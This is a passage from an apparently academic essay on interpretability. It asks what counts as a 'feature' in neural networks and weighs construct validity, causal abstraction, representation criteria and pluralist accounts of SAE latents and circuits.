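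It also isn't always clear what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that both can be worth studying and that the analysis should treat them alike. For example, some latents tend to raise the error on every text. This is a nuisance to someone looking for a French feature, but it may be the main result for someone who wants to know which latents matter most to the network.

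### Reliability and validity

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Most comparisons fall between these extremes. Rerunning the description test on new French texts is near the reliability end. Using human raters instead of a judge model is a little closer to validity, and comparing firing with steering is closer still.

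The second invented table shows that reliability can be high without validity. All its reliabilities are at least 0.80 because any bias in a test recurs when the test is repeated. Similarly, Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature's recurrence in several dictionaries does not validate the meaning researchers have given it.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for studying circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together), includes a reliability index for interventions. It reruns the search for a circuit and combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

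$$R_1 = \frac{\bar\rho + 1}{2}, \qquad R_2 = \text{average size of the effect}, \qquad R_3 = 1 - \frac{\text{SD of the effect}}{|\text{average effect}|}$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the components' scores in different runs, $R_2$ is relative to a baseline, and negative values of $R_3$ are set to zero. The index is the harmonic mean of the three. If $\bar\rho$ is 0.6, the effect is half the maximum and its standard deviation is a fifth of its average, the index is 0.67. If $\bar\rho$ is 0 instead, meaning the runs don't agree at all about the components, the index only falls to 0.57, so the three numbers are worth looking at separately. None of them depends on whether the researcher has described the circuit correctly.

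### Two ways a name can mislead

The matrix can expose what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. If some latents detect French and others make the model produce it, and researchers call both "French features", their description and control scores for French will disagree even if both tests are reliable. Someone who reads that a model has a French feature then can't know whether it detects French or produces it.

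The jangle fallacy is to assume that two things are different because they have different names. Campbell and Fiske discuss a classic case, a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three ways of measuring social intelligence correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, and with mental alertness measured in other ways at 0.29 to 0.40. Social intelligence scores agreed with each other no better than they agreed with scores for mental alertness, so there was little reason to regard social intelligence as a separate trait.

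A researcher might label one group of latents "legal language" and another "formal style" when both groups represent the same attribute. If scores for the two concepts correlate with each other across tests as highly as scores for either concept alone do, the labels probably describe one attribute. Testing each concept separately would not reveal this, because each label could pass every test.

### What researchers have done so far

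Most attempts to apply construct validity to AI concern a model's behaviour. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, urge researchers to define a concept explicitly before choosing how to measure it, then check the measurements for convergent and discriminant validity (measures of the same concept should agree, and measures of different concepts should not). The concepts they have in mind are capabilities, behaviours and social effects.

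*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted the matrix to 56 benchmarks. It assigned each benchmark a concept and tested whether two benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than two for different concepts. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave models two personality questionnaires. It required the two measures of a trait to correlate with each other more strongly than with measures of other traits, by more than 0.40 on average. Both measures are questionnaires, so agreement between them is closer to reliability than agreement between a questionnaire and, for example, a record of what the model does for its users would be.

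Within neural networks, this approach is most developed for circuits. A researcher can find circuits for several tasks by several methods and measure how much their components overlap. Circuits found for the same task by different methods should overlap more than circuits found for different tasks by the same method. *CircuitKIT* offers a related check that scores each task's circuit on every other task, which could reveal that supposedly different circuits are interchangeable.

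Nobody appears to have published a full matrix for features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can search SAEs for features, comes fairly close. It scores the features the agents choose on how strongly and selectively they fire and on how well they steer. Several agents found features that separated the test texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features steered reliably. The benchmark doesn't test reconstruction or compare scores across concepts. AxBench and the study by Arad and colleagues also compare how a latent detects and steers its own concept, but not how it scores for others. Campbell and Fiske found that most published work in psychology was incomplete in the same way, and that incomplete matrices tend to hide how much the method contributes to the scores.

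The amount of computation is probably not the obstacle. The invented example requires 4,500 scores, or 9,000 with the repeat tests, while Arad and colleagues computed 13,600. Psychologists still use the matrix widely, as Marsh and colleagues note, but this hasn't settled whether their tests are valid. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to check their measures against a nomological network, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

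### A bad test or a missing attribute

Suppose someone did fill in the matrix and the tests hardly agreed. A defender of a single concept of feature could reply that the tests are bad. This is often a fair reply, because noise alone lowers correlations. If *r* is the correlation between two tests and their reliabilities are $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$, the correlation without random error would be about

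$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{11}\, r_{22}}}$$

In the second invented table, the description and control scores for French correlate at 0.20. Their reliabilities are 0.92 and 0.84, so correcting for reliability raises the correlation only to 0.23, and noise can't explain why it is so low. If the reliabilities had been 0.40 and 0.30, the corrected correlation would have been 0.58, and it would have been sensible to use more texts and prompts. Marsh and colleagues handle measurement noise more thoroughly by measuring each combination of trait and method in several ways and estimating the correlations between the underlying variables. Correcting for reliability doesn't remove a bias that repeats every time, because such a bias counts as reliable.

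Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. If adding a French latent's direction leaves the output in English, the latent may not be a French feature, French features may not control the output language, or the edit may have been too weak. A single failure doesn't show which explanation is right. Philosophers of measurement add that no amount of evidence can strictly settle the choice, because one can always attribute a disagreement to an undiscovered systematic error.

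Blaming low agreement on a bad test is useful if the explanation names the fault and predicts what will happen when researchers fix it. The complaint that AxBench relied on poor labels implied that better labels would improve steering, and latents that Jørgensen and Hansen matched to forum tags did steer much better. An appeal to an unknown fault predicts nothing. The same standard applies to splitting the concept in two when tests disagree. Cronbach and Meehl allow this kind of revision but require researchers to test the new version on fresh data. If detecting French and producing French are separate attributes, each should have its own reliable tests, and the tests for each attribute should agree with one another on latents that researchers did not use to draw the distinction.

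A good theory might even predict that the tests disagree. For example, latents that detect a word like "primary" might seldom promote it, while latents that detect a topic like baseball might often promote that topic. A matrix could then look like the first invented table for topics but show almost no agreement between description and control for single words. The two tests would measure one attribute for topics and two for single words, and a single average over all concepts would hide this difference.

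## The case for a single concept of feature

A network may contain only one kind of thing that deserves the name "feature", even if words and topics give different patterns of results on the three tests. Defending this view requires saying what a feature is and why each test is good or poor evidence of one. One account defines a feature by its causal role, another requires several conditions to hold together, and a third infers that features are real from the success of explanations that mention them.

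### Causal role comes first

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, collects five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning. A unit meets all five if the inputs that activate it belong together, its firing is a dependable sign of one concept, a few words are enough to describe it, it has only one causal role, and nothing would be gained by splitting it into smaller components.

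The paper's main claim is that these criteria do different jobs. Some are evidence that a unit is monosemantic, much as a fever is evidence of an infection, and others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Only two are constitutive, which means that satisfying them is what being monosemantic consists in:

1. The unit maps onto a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation.
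2. Breaking the unit into smaller parts doesn't improve the explanation at the chosen grain, or level of detail.

In the cubes and eggs example, the next layer reads colour with one neuron and shape with another, so a latent for red cubes affects the output through two variables, and an explanation that separates red from cube is better. A latent for red affects the output through only one variable. Splitting it into red cubes and red eggs would add nothing, because the colour neuron responds the same way to both. On this account, the reconstruction test gave the wrong answer when it favoured the object dictionary, a conclusion that a strict operationalist couldn't draw.

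Criteria based only on firing are then evidence at most. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) measures how much of a neuron's response belongs to the feature it responds to most:

$$r = \frac{\text{strongest response to a single feature}}{\text{sum of responses to all features}}$$

Each response is the neuron's activation when only one feature is present, and negative responses count as zero in the sum. A neuron that responds to one feature at 0.9 and to another at 0.1 scores 0.9, and the paper calls neurons above 0.999 monosemantic. But a neuron can score 1 even if nothing in the network uses its output.

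Label scores have a different fault, in that they measure how well someone can describe a latent, not how many meanings it has. Zhang and Wang point out that a latent with five unrelated meanings can score as well as a latent with one meaning if the label lists all five.

Causal measures and firing measures can also change independently. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* trained an image model with an extra term that encourages related units to lie close together. The resulting clusters of units were 2.79 times as causally sufficient as random sets of the same size, but the usual monosemanticity scores for single neurons didn't change. The experiment compares clusters with neurons, so it doesn't show that any one unit gained a single role.

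The causal account assumes that interpretability aims to explain a network's behaviour by its mechanisms. On that assumption, a unit that doesn't affect behaviour can't help explain it, even if it fires consistently for one concept. Someone who only wants to read information out of a network need not accept this assumption.

### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property in a particular task:

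- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding takes these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition.

The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is the uncertainty they remove:

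$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

If half of all passages are French, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If a probe is always 99% sure of its answer and is right on 99% of new passages, its average loss is about 0.08 bits. The uncertainty about *Z* that remains once the activations are known can't be greater than the probe's loss, so the activations must carry at least 0.92 bits about *Z*. A successful probe is therefore enough to show that the activations carry information about *Z*.

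To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher removes that information and checks whether the network does worse. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the information, so Harding requires an edit that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain but leaves probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

Finally, the output has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If a layer represents whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two words closer to 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has done some damage, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

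For the "primary" latent, removing the information should make the model less likely to predict "school", not less likely to write "primary".

The possibility of error matters because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent a word's part of speech incorrectly. To test it, the researcher edits the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the result supports the explanation.

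The same idea could help researchers choose between labels. The latent labelled "references to coffee" also fires on "coffin". That is an error if the latent represents coffee, but not if it represents the letters "coff". A researcher could turn the latent down on "coffin". If the model's predictions improved, later layers had probably been treating the word as a reference to coffee.

Philosophers disagree about the error condition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, in Fred Dretske's sense of information, a state carries the information that something is so only if it *is* so, which rules out error. Harding avoids this problem by using a statistical notion of information, since a strong correlation can still fail in a particular case. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything.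 It also objects to tying representation to a task, because this makes claims about what a network represents less general. For example, a unit might represent French when the model translates but not when it does arithmetic. This loss of generality is a real drawback, though researchers can limit it by testing several tasks.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature more briefly, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of a concept. This leaves open whether a unit that detects a concept in the input must affect the same concept in the output. A strict reading excludes the "primary" latent as a feature for "primary", while a loose reading includes it because predicting "school" is behaviour associated with the word "primary". Harding's definition is more useful here because it requires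 the researcher to say which effect to expect.

### How a unit gets its content

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe how a network's causal structure could satisfy all three of these conditions. Causal abstraction compares a network *L* with a simpler algorithm *H*. One map, $\tau$, translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and another, $\omega$, translates edits to the network into edits to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted edit *i*,

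$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

In words, if we edit the network, run it and translate the result, we get the same answer as if we first translate the edit and then run the algorithm with it. An interchange intervention tests whether this holds for one edit.

In their main example, a network sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike in one respect: either both pairs match internally, or neither does. The algorithm has a variable for whether the first two pictures are the same and another for whether the second two are, and it answers yes if the variables agree. In a hand-built network, two neurons handle the first pair:

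$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Both neurons are zero exactly when the pictures are the same, so the pair corresponds to one variable. Neither neuron is enough alone. For example, if $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1, the first neuron is zero even though the pictures differ.

Suppose the second pair shows two faces. The variable for that pair carries information about whether their expressions match, and the answer depends on it. If a researcher sets it to "different" when both faces are smiling, both its value and the answer are wrong. The neurons that play the variable's role get their content from it. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, so the theory covers only the units in between. In a trained network, researchers found this algorithm only after rotating the axes of a layer, so directions rather than neurons played the role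 of the algorithm's variables.

Errors that a network makes without an edit are harder to account for. Suppose the network wrongly treats one pair of pictures as the same. A modified algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. We can call it a mistake only if we prefer the original algorithm, perhaps because it is simpler, even though it fits slightly worse. The causal facts alone don't justify that preference.

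### The no-miracles argument

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posit to explain what they can see. They apply the no-miracles argument twice:

1. Trained networks predict new data very accurately. This would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world. So networks contain real representations, and each network has an ideal explanation in terms of them.
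2. Suppose a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations meet Harding's conditions. This would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ideal one. So it is approximately right, and the features it mentions are real.

Similar reasoning applies to a single unit. Suppose a latent fires on French, deleting it harms the model's French, and the components that produce French words read from it. A French feature would explain all three results, which would otherwise each need their own explanation. Agreement between different tests is therefore evidence for a common cause, although that cause need not be a feature. For example, the correlation that Hu and colleagues found between stability and monosemanticity ratings could also arise because some SAEs were better trained.

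The argument is more a reason to believe in features than a definition of them, since its conditions come from Harding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ideal explanation is unique, but an explanation's success doesn't establish this, because two different explanations might both succeed.

The strength of the argument depends on what share of researchers' proposed explanations are true. Suppose every true explanation passes their tests and 5% of false ones do too. If only one proposed explanation in a hundred is true, a pass raises the probability that an explanation is true to only about 17%. But if half of all proposed explanations pass, about 47% of all those proposed must be true, and a pass raises the probability to about 95%.

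*The probabilistic no miracles argument* (Sprenger, 2015) similarly concludes that the argument's force depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories are. Explanations of neural networks have not been very stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the case of networks trained on group operations (rules for combining things such as rotations). Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm to explain these networks in 2023. Stander and colleagues called that explanation incomplete in 2024 and proposed another, and a third team then found both incomplete. A defender can reply that the third explanation covers the earlier two, which looks like progress towards a single answer.

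*Explaining AI's successes* makes the argument more modest by replacing its authors' earlier claim that successful AI systems contain representations with a claim about "quasi-representations". They consider this version more plausible, partly because anti-realists can accept it too. For the same reason, it gives less support to the view that features are real parts of a network.

### Three test cases

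The accounts differ in what they take as basic, but they give similar verdicts on three awkward cases.

| Case | Causal role | Information, use and error | No-miracles argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit fires reliably but has no effect | Not a feature | Not a feature, because the network doesn't use it | Not a feature, because the argument borrows the use condition |
| A direction steers the output but never occurs naturally | Not a feature, if only natural values count | Not a feature, because it carries no information | No reason to believe in it |
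| Two units hold the same variable | One feature, held by the pair | One feature, if the researcher edits both | One feature in two places |

In the network that outputs $h_2$, $h_1$ is a unit that fires but has no effect. It always has the same value as $h_2$, but no later computation uses it, so it has no causal role. Harding's conditions, however, apply to a layer's whole pattern of activations. Removing the information from the layer means editing both numbers, which makes the output worse. The layer therefore represents the property, although $h_1$ contributes nothing. Predictive success alone might count $h_1$ as a feature, since an explanation that predicts every activation in the layer has to predict this one too, but the use condition excludes it.

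In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, the activation is (*a*, 0, *a*) on every input. The dormant middle entry therefore carries no information, but editing it changes the output. Whether it has a causal role depends on which edits count. When Geiger and colleagues group neurons into variables, they consider only states that the network reaches on actual inputs or through edits built from such states, so the entry has no causal role. More general forms of causal abstraction also allow artificial edits, and could give it one.

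The "illusory" direction from that network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, is harder to exclude because the activation along it does vary with the input. Setting that part of the activation to zero gives

$$(a, 0, a) \rightarrow (a/2,\; -a/2,\; a)$$

and the output, twice the second entry plus the third, falls from *a* to 0. A simple ablation therefore suggests that the network uses this direction. But the third entry still contains *a*, so a probe that reads it is as certain as before. By Harding's standard the edit hasn't removed the information, and the damage is not evidence of use.

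Redundancy causes the opposite error in ablation. If either of two latents is enough to keep the output French, only deleting both turns it into English. Causal abstraction can map a set of units to one variable, so under it the pair is one feature. Harding's requirement that *every* plausible probe become less certain also leads the researcher to edit both. An explanation that mentioned only one latent would wrongly predict that deleting it turns the output into English.

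This agreement would be more impressive if the accounts were independent. But they all require that the network use the feature, and the no-miracles argument takes its conditions from Harding, who helped develop the causal theory of content.

### Would many features be left?

Requiring several conditions at once could exclude most of what researchers now call features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that many SAE features may be non-causal or illusory. In one experiment, Arad and colleagues excluded about 60% of latents with a very low output-score threshold.

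That figure probably overstates the problem, because latents like the one for "primary" would fail even though later layers seem to use them. A fair count would need an expected effect for each latent and might exclude far fewer of them. Harding also treats evidence for a representation as a matter of degree, with the threshold depending on what the researcher wants to explain.

Legal language is usually formal, though, so an edit that removes information about one property may unavoidably remove information about the other. Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which property the layer represents. A defender of a single concept can accept both this indeterminacy and a short list of features, because a definition of "feature" doesn't have to guarantee that there are many.

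### The choice of grain

The causal account allows splitting a unit if doing so would improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain". If a researcher wants to know why a model answers in French, one French feature may be enough. If a colleague wants to predict which French words it will use, separate features for French in recipes and in court rulings will explain more. Both could be right about how many features there are. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a forum post, raises a related difficulty. It states the assumption of monosemanticity as the claim that every represented variable has a single meaning in a good description of the network, and admits that this is hard to make precise.

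A defender of a single concept can reply that the level of detail in an analysis affects which features a researcher finds, not what a feature is. Similarly, a geographer can count countries or provinces without changing the meaning of "territory". This reply works well as long as smaller features fit inside larger ones and each has a causal role at its own level.

It works less well when researchers disagree about what makes an explanation better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". They add that someone has to choose how to measure precision. One measure might score how well an explanation predicts the next word, and another how well it predicts whether the model refuses a request. A split could improve the explanation by one measure but not the other, even though neither explanation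 is more detailed.

### More than one causal model

Several algorithms may fit the same network. Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm will fit if the maps are unrestricted, but this problem also arises in a much simpler case. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the picture task in which one part computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. Another part computes whether the first two match, but the output doesn't depend on it. No part computes whether the last two match.

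A researcher can still find that variable by defining it as true whenever the two parts agree. If the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must also match, and the other combinations work the same way. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares the pairs separately. But to change the variable for the first pair, the researcher has to rewrite how the circuit computes its answer. The translation also turns a part with no effect into part of a feature, so whether such units count as part of a feature depends on which translations one allows.

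Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, but deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair separately, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. They expect such predictions to succeed only if the algorithm's variables correspond to parts native to how the system works. They cite experiments in which causal variables that researchers found with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

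This requirement rules out many contrived translations, but more than one model may remain. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to depend on the kind of system and the task. One could still define a feature as a variable in whichever causal model best predicts new behaviour, but researchers would have to specify which behaviour they mean if the best model for predicting how a network translates text isn't the best for predicting when it refuses requests.

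## The case for several concepts of feature

If the best model for predicting how a network translates differs from the best one for predicting its refusals, researchers could give up on a single definition of "feature" and use different ones for different purposes. Someone who wants to sort documents by language needs a state that distinguishes French from other languages, whether or not the network uses it. Someone who wants to explain why a model answers in French needs a state that the network does use. Someone who wants to make the model answer in French needs something they can change to get that result, which may be a direction that hardly varies on ordinary inputs. No single property of internal states serves all these purposes, so pluralists want researchers to state the purpose when they call something a feature.

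Researchers already apply the word "feature" to different objects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, SAE latents and the nodes of circuits, each with its own assumptions about what makes a unit interpretable. Pluralists care about which property a researcher claims the object has, because the type of object doesn't determine this. For example, a neuron and a latent can both carry information about French, and either can fail to affect the output.

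### Information, usability and use

The fullest version of the argument is in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which covers both brains and AI and sorts concepts of representation into three levels.

At Level 1, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. A person's heart rate represents their excitement, and every layer of a network represents the input. This permissive concept lets researchers study, for example, whether a layer keeps exactly the information a task requires, without first settling what a "real" representation is. But information alone doesn't determine what a state is about. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. They carry information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, so at Level 1 they represent all of these. Level 1 also doesn't allow a state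 to misrepresent anything. People wearing glasses that flip the image reach to the wrong side, although their visual systems carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's.

At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or come in a format that the system could use. Signals from the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but a linear decoder can't extract that information until later brain areas have transformed the signals. Level 2 can therefore explain what this processing achieves, whereas Level 1 can't, because processing never adds information about the input and usually destroys some.

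Level 2 also allows for errors. Suppose a brain area responds to an electrical outlet exactly as it does to a face. At Level 1, it represents "face or outlet". At Level 2, if its function is to identify people, it has misrepresented the outlet as a face. But this conclusion depends on what researchers assume about the system's goals and the decoder. The system may never use the information, so Level 2 explains only how it *could* perform a task.

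Level 3 counts only states that the system uses. For example, interventions on a motion-sensitive area of monkeys' brains changed the monkeys' judgements of which way dots were moving. Such evidence can leave open what a state represents. One region of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the attack on prey, but after decades of research people still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects. Level 3 also leaves out states that matter only later. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't use it to understand anyone yet, but may do so after learning the language.

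Baker and colleagues stress that later levels are not more correct than earlier ones and don't simply add conditions to them. For example, an imagined route through a maze is a Level 2 representation because it can help an animal plan, even though it carries no information about the animal's present surroundings.

Applied to latents, the description test gives evidence for Level 1, and a linear probe gives evidence for Level 2. The reconstruction test fits less well. Baker and colleagues mention sparse coding as one standard of usefulness at Level 2, but the researcher constructs an SAE's sparse code, and perhaps no part of the network uses it. The control test can support Level 3, but not if the edit works through a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. In that case, the direction is a tool for the researcher. Baker and colleagues allow for outside users of this kind, such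 as a security system that could identify people by their brain waves regardless of what those waves represent in the brain.

This gives at least four claims that someone might make about the "French text" latent.

| Claim | What has to be true | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about French | Its firing changes the probability that the text is French | Whether the network could use this information |
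| It makes French usable | A decoder as simple as the next layer could read French from it | Whether any later layer does |
| The network uses it for French | On ordinary inputs, later layers depend on it when they process French | Whether it stands for French or for something that accompanies French |
| It is a handle on French output | Adding its direction turns the output French | Whether the network ever produces French this way |

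### A spectrum from memorised cases to primitives

Another form of pluralism places features on a spectrum. At one end, each feature stands for a single memorised case. In the middle, each stands for a class of inputs that the network treats alike. At the other end, features are computational primitives, the basic variables of the algorithm that the network carries out. For the cubes and eggs, the three kinds would be one feature per picture, one per type of object, and features for colour and shape.

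French nouns are a less artificial example. Suppose a model has to choose between "le" and "la" for 1,000 nouns. A researcher could describe its behaviour with 1,000 features, one for each noun, or with one feature for each common ending, since most nouns in "-age" take "le" and nearly all in "-tion" take "la". If the network computes a single variable for gender, that variable would be the primitive.

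Primitives are hard to find even in tiny networks. Researchers who studied a network trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face) checked one layer on every possible input and concluded that it multiplies pairs of numbers. One of them later suspected that it did so by the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

with straight segments approximating each square. Further work showed that the layer approximates a trigonometric integral instead. The original description fitted the layer's outputs well, although nobody yet knew how the layer produced them.

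The case for the middle of the spectrum comes from software testing. Programmers divide possible inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, then test a few inputs from each. If a network's internal activity is similar for nouns with the same ending but differs between endings, a researcher can check a few dozen endings instead of 1,000 nouns. Features for single cases can also be useful where the network has memorised facts, such as celebrities' birthdays.

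This shortcut works only if the classes are uniform. "Plage" and "page" end in "-age" but take "la", so someone who tested only "garage" and "village" would miss the exceptions. A description that uses the wrong features may also fail on new inputs. A network that relies on endings and one that has memorized each noun could give the same answers for all 1,000 nouns but different answers for an invented one. To tell the networks apart without such a noun, a researcher has to look at their internal activity.

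### Words, practice and the network itself

The weakest form of pluralism holds only that people use the word "feature" for several properties and should say which one they mean. The evidence supports this well, since in AxBench success at detecting a concept did not predict success at steering. Critics can ask why researchers should keep the word at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) describes a similar challenge to the word "objectivity", which is that if people use it for several values, it may be clearer to discuss those values directly. Researchers could likewise speak of "detectors" for French and "handles" for steering toward it. Whether they keep the word "feature" matters little as long as they specify which property they mean.

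Chang (2016), in *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, defends a stronger pluralism about scientific practice. He argues that each field should maintain several "systems of practice", coherent sets of activities with particular aims. He counts at least five in 19th-century atomic chemistry. In one, chemists worked out the relative weights of atoms, and in another they explained chemical reactions by electrical attraction. In a third, Amedeo Avogadro reasoned from the volumes of gases that water was H₂O, where John Dalton had proposed HO. Avogadro's reasoning required hydrogen atoms to form pairs, but the electrical chemists thought that two like atoms must repel each other. In the fourth system, chemists classified compounds by which atoms could replace which, and in the fifth they investigated the shapes of molecules.

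In the 1860s, the concept of valency (how many bonds an atom can form) helped unite the last three systems. The drawback was that organic chemists stopped trying to explain why bonds form and break, while others kept working on that question with electrical ideas. If chemists had dropped the electrical system when it conflicted with the formula H₂O, they might have lost that work.

Chang's argument holds even if the world has only one correct description. Researchers who are looking for one true set of features should still try several approaches while they don't know how to find it, so it makes sense for some to study neurons while others study SAEs. But there can be good reasons to abandon an approach. Chang believes that chemists were wrong to abandon phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly release. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*,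 replies that they had strong reasons to prefer Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory, including reasons to trust its supporters. Similarly, there is less reason to keep pursuing a method for finding features if it keeps failing checks that its rivals pass.

The strongest form of this view holds that the network itself can be correctly divided into features in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's main example of this kind of claim is biological species. Biologists interested in ancestry, reproduction or ecology divide organisms differently, and many philosophers accept several of these divisions as correct. This doesn't make every division acceptable. Scientists can learn a lot about gold and about tigers, but very little about the category "gold or tiger". A set of features should similarly support predictions beyond the data that researchers used to find it.

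Finding one part of a network that detects French and another that produces it doesn't support this strongest form of the view, because a single inventory could list both. Better evidence would be two inventories of the same layer that both predict new results but can't be combined. The circle that represents the time of year comes close, since one can choose its directions in many ways, but a simple rotation turns one choice into another, so the choices seem to describe a single structure.

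Comparing networks could provide evidence against the strongest form of this view. Ronge and colleagues distinguish the claim that all models converge on the same fundamental primitives from a weaker claim that features depend on the task, data and architecture. Convergence would suggest that one inventory of features is privileged. It is harder to establish because the latents researchers find vary with the size and seed of the SAE, but some of this variation probably comes from the SAEs rather than the networks.

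### Doubts that networks divide into features

Perhaps no catalogue of features, of any kind, could fully describe a network. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith questions the idea that a network works entirely with directions that each have one understandable meaning. If this were true, a large enough catalogue of features would fully describe the network. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but this doesn't show that they represent everything that way.

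Smith's main alternative is tacit representation, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave that move a better expected result. Some variable must record the choice, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. A network could likewise move knights correctly through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, without any state that represents the rule for how knights move. Explicit representations also can't explain everything a network does. If researchers find an Arabic feature, they still have to explain how the network recognises Arabic, and any further features they cite would need the same kind of explanation.

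A counter in a program's loop has a clear function but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network has variables like this, someone who reads the texts that activate them may find no pattern. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that the title should have called the hypothesis wrong, but that SAEs remain useful for exploring models if researchers treat them as approximations.

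Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, questions whether latents are parts of a word's meaning. SAE latents can rebuild an activation, but that doesn't show that they are parts of its meaning, or that a model builds the meaning of "king" out of features such as *royal* and *masculine*. Similarly, someone could print every English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten columns, and reassemble many words from shared columns, but no one could learn anything about the words' meanings from the columns.

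Grindrod looks at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, where only four latents in a one-layer model make a noticeable contribution. One responds to forms of "grow", and the other three respond to verbs ending in "-ing", first-person passages and verbs involving the body. The first already supplies most of the word's meaning, so the set doesn't look like a definition. Grindrod prefers holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, such as which words are closest to it in the model's space. Latents would then be further items in this web of relations, on a par with words. This argument is only about meaning, so the four latents might still be the right parts for explaining how the model predicts the next word.

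Pluralists who claim only that the word "feature" has several meanings can accept both doubts. They can ask whether a whole layer carries information about legal chess moves, and whether the network uses that information, without dividing the layer into features. The doubts are more serious for the strongest form of pluralism, which requires at least two successful ways to divide the network.

### Objections to pluralism

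A pluralist can give each purpose its own concept without accepting Bridgman's view that every procedure defines one, because the pluralist distinguishes properties of the network, and several procedures can test for the same property. For example, researchers can test whether an animal's brain uses a certain state by stimulating or disabling that state, or by changing what the animal sees. In studies of frogs, researchers replaced worms with cardboard cutouts that kept only their general shape and movement. The frogs attacked as before, which suggests that they don't use the worm's other features to recognise prey. Unlike a strict operationalist, a pluralist can also say that one of these tests gave the wrong result, for instance because a backup component hid the effect of disabling a state.

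The slide is a danger at Level 2, where a linear decoder and a small neural network could give two different concepts of "usable". Researchers can avoid it by matching the decoder to what the next layer can compute, which is a fact about the network.

Critics can also say that pluralism protects every result from refutation. When a latent fails to steer, its discoverer can reply that it was only ever meant to carry information. In the comments on the post about the strong feature hypothesis, Smith points out a similar move, in which people rescue the hypothesis from counterexamples by making the definition of "feature" vaguer. Extra concepts also give a worthless latent more chances to succeed. If it has a 5% chance of passing each of three independent tests, its chance of passing at least one is

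$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

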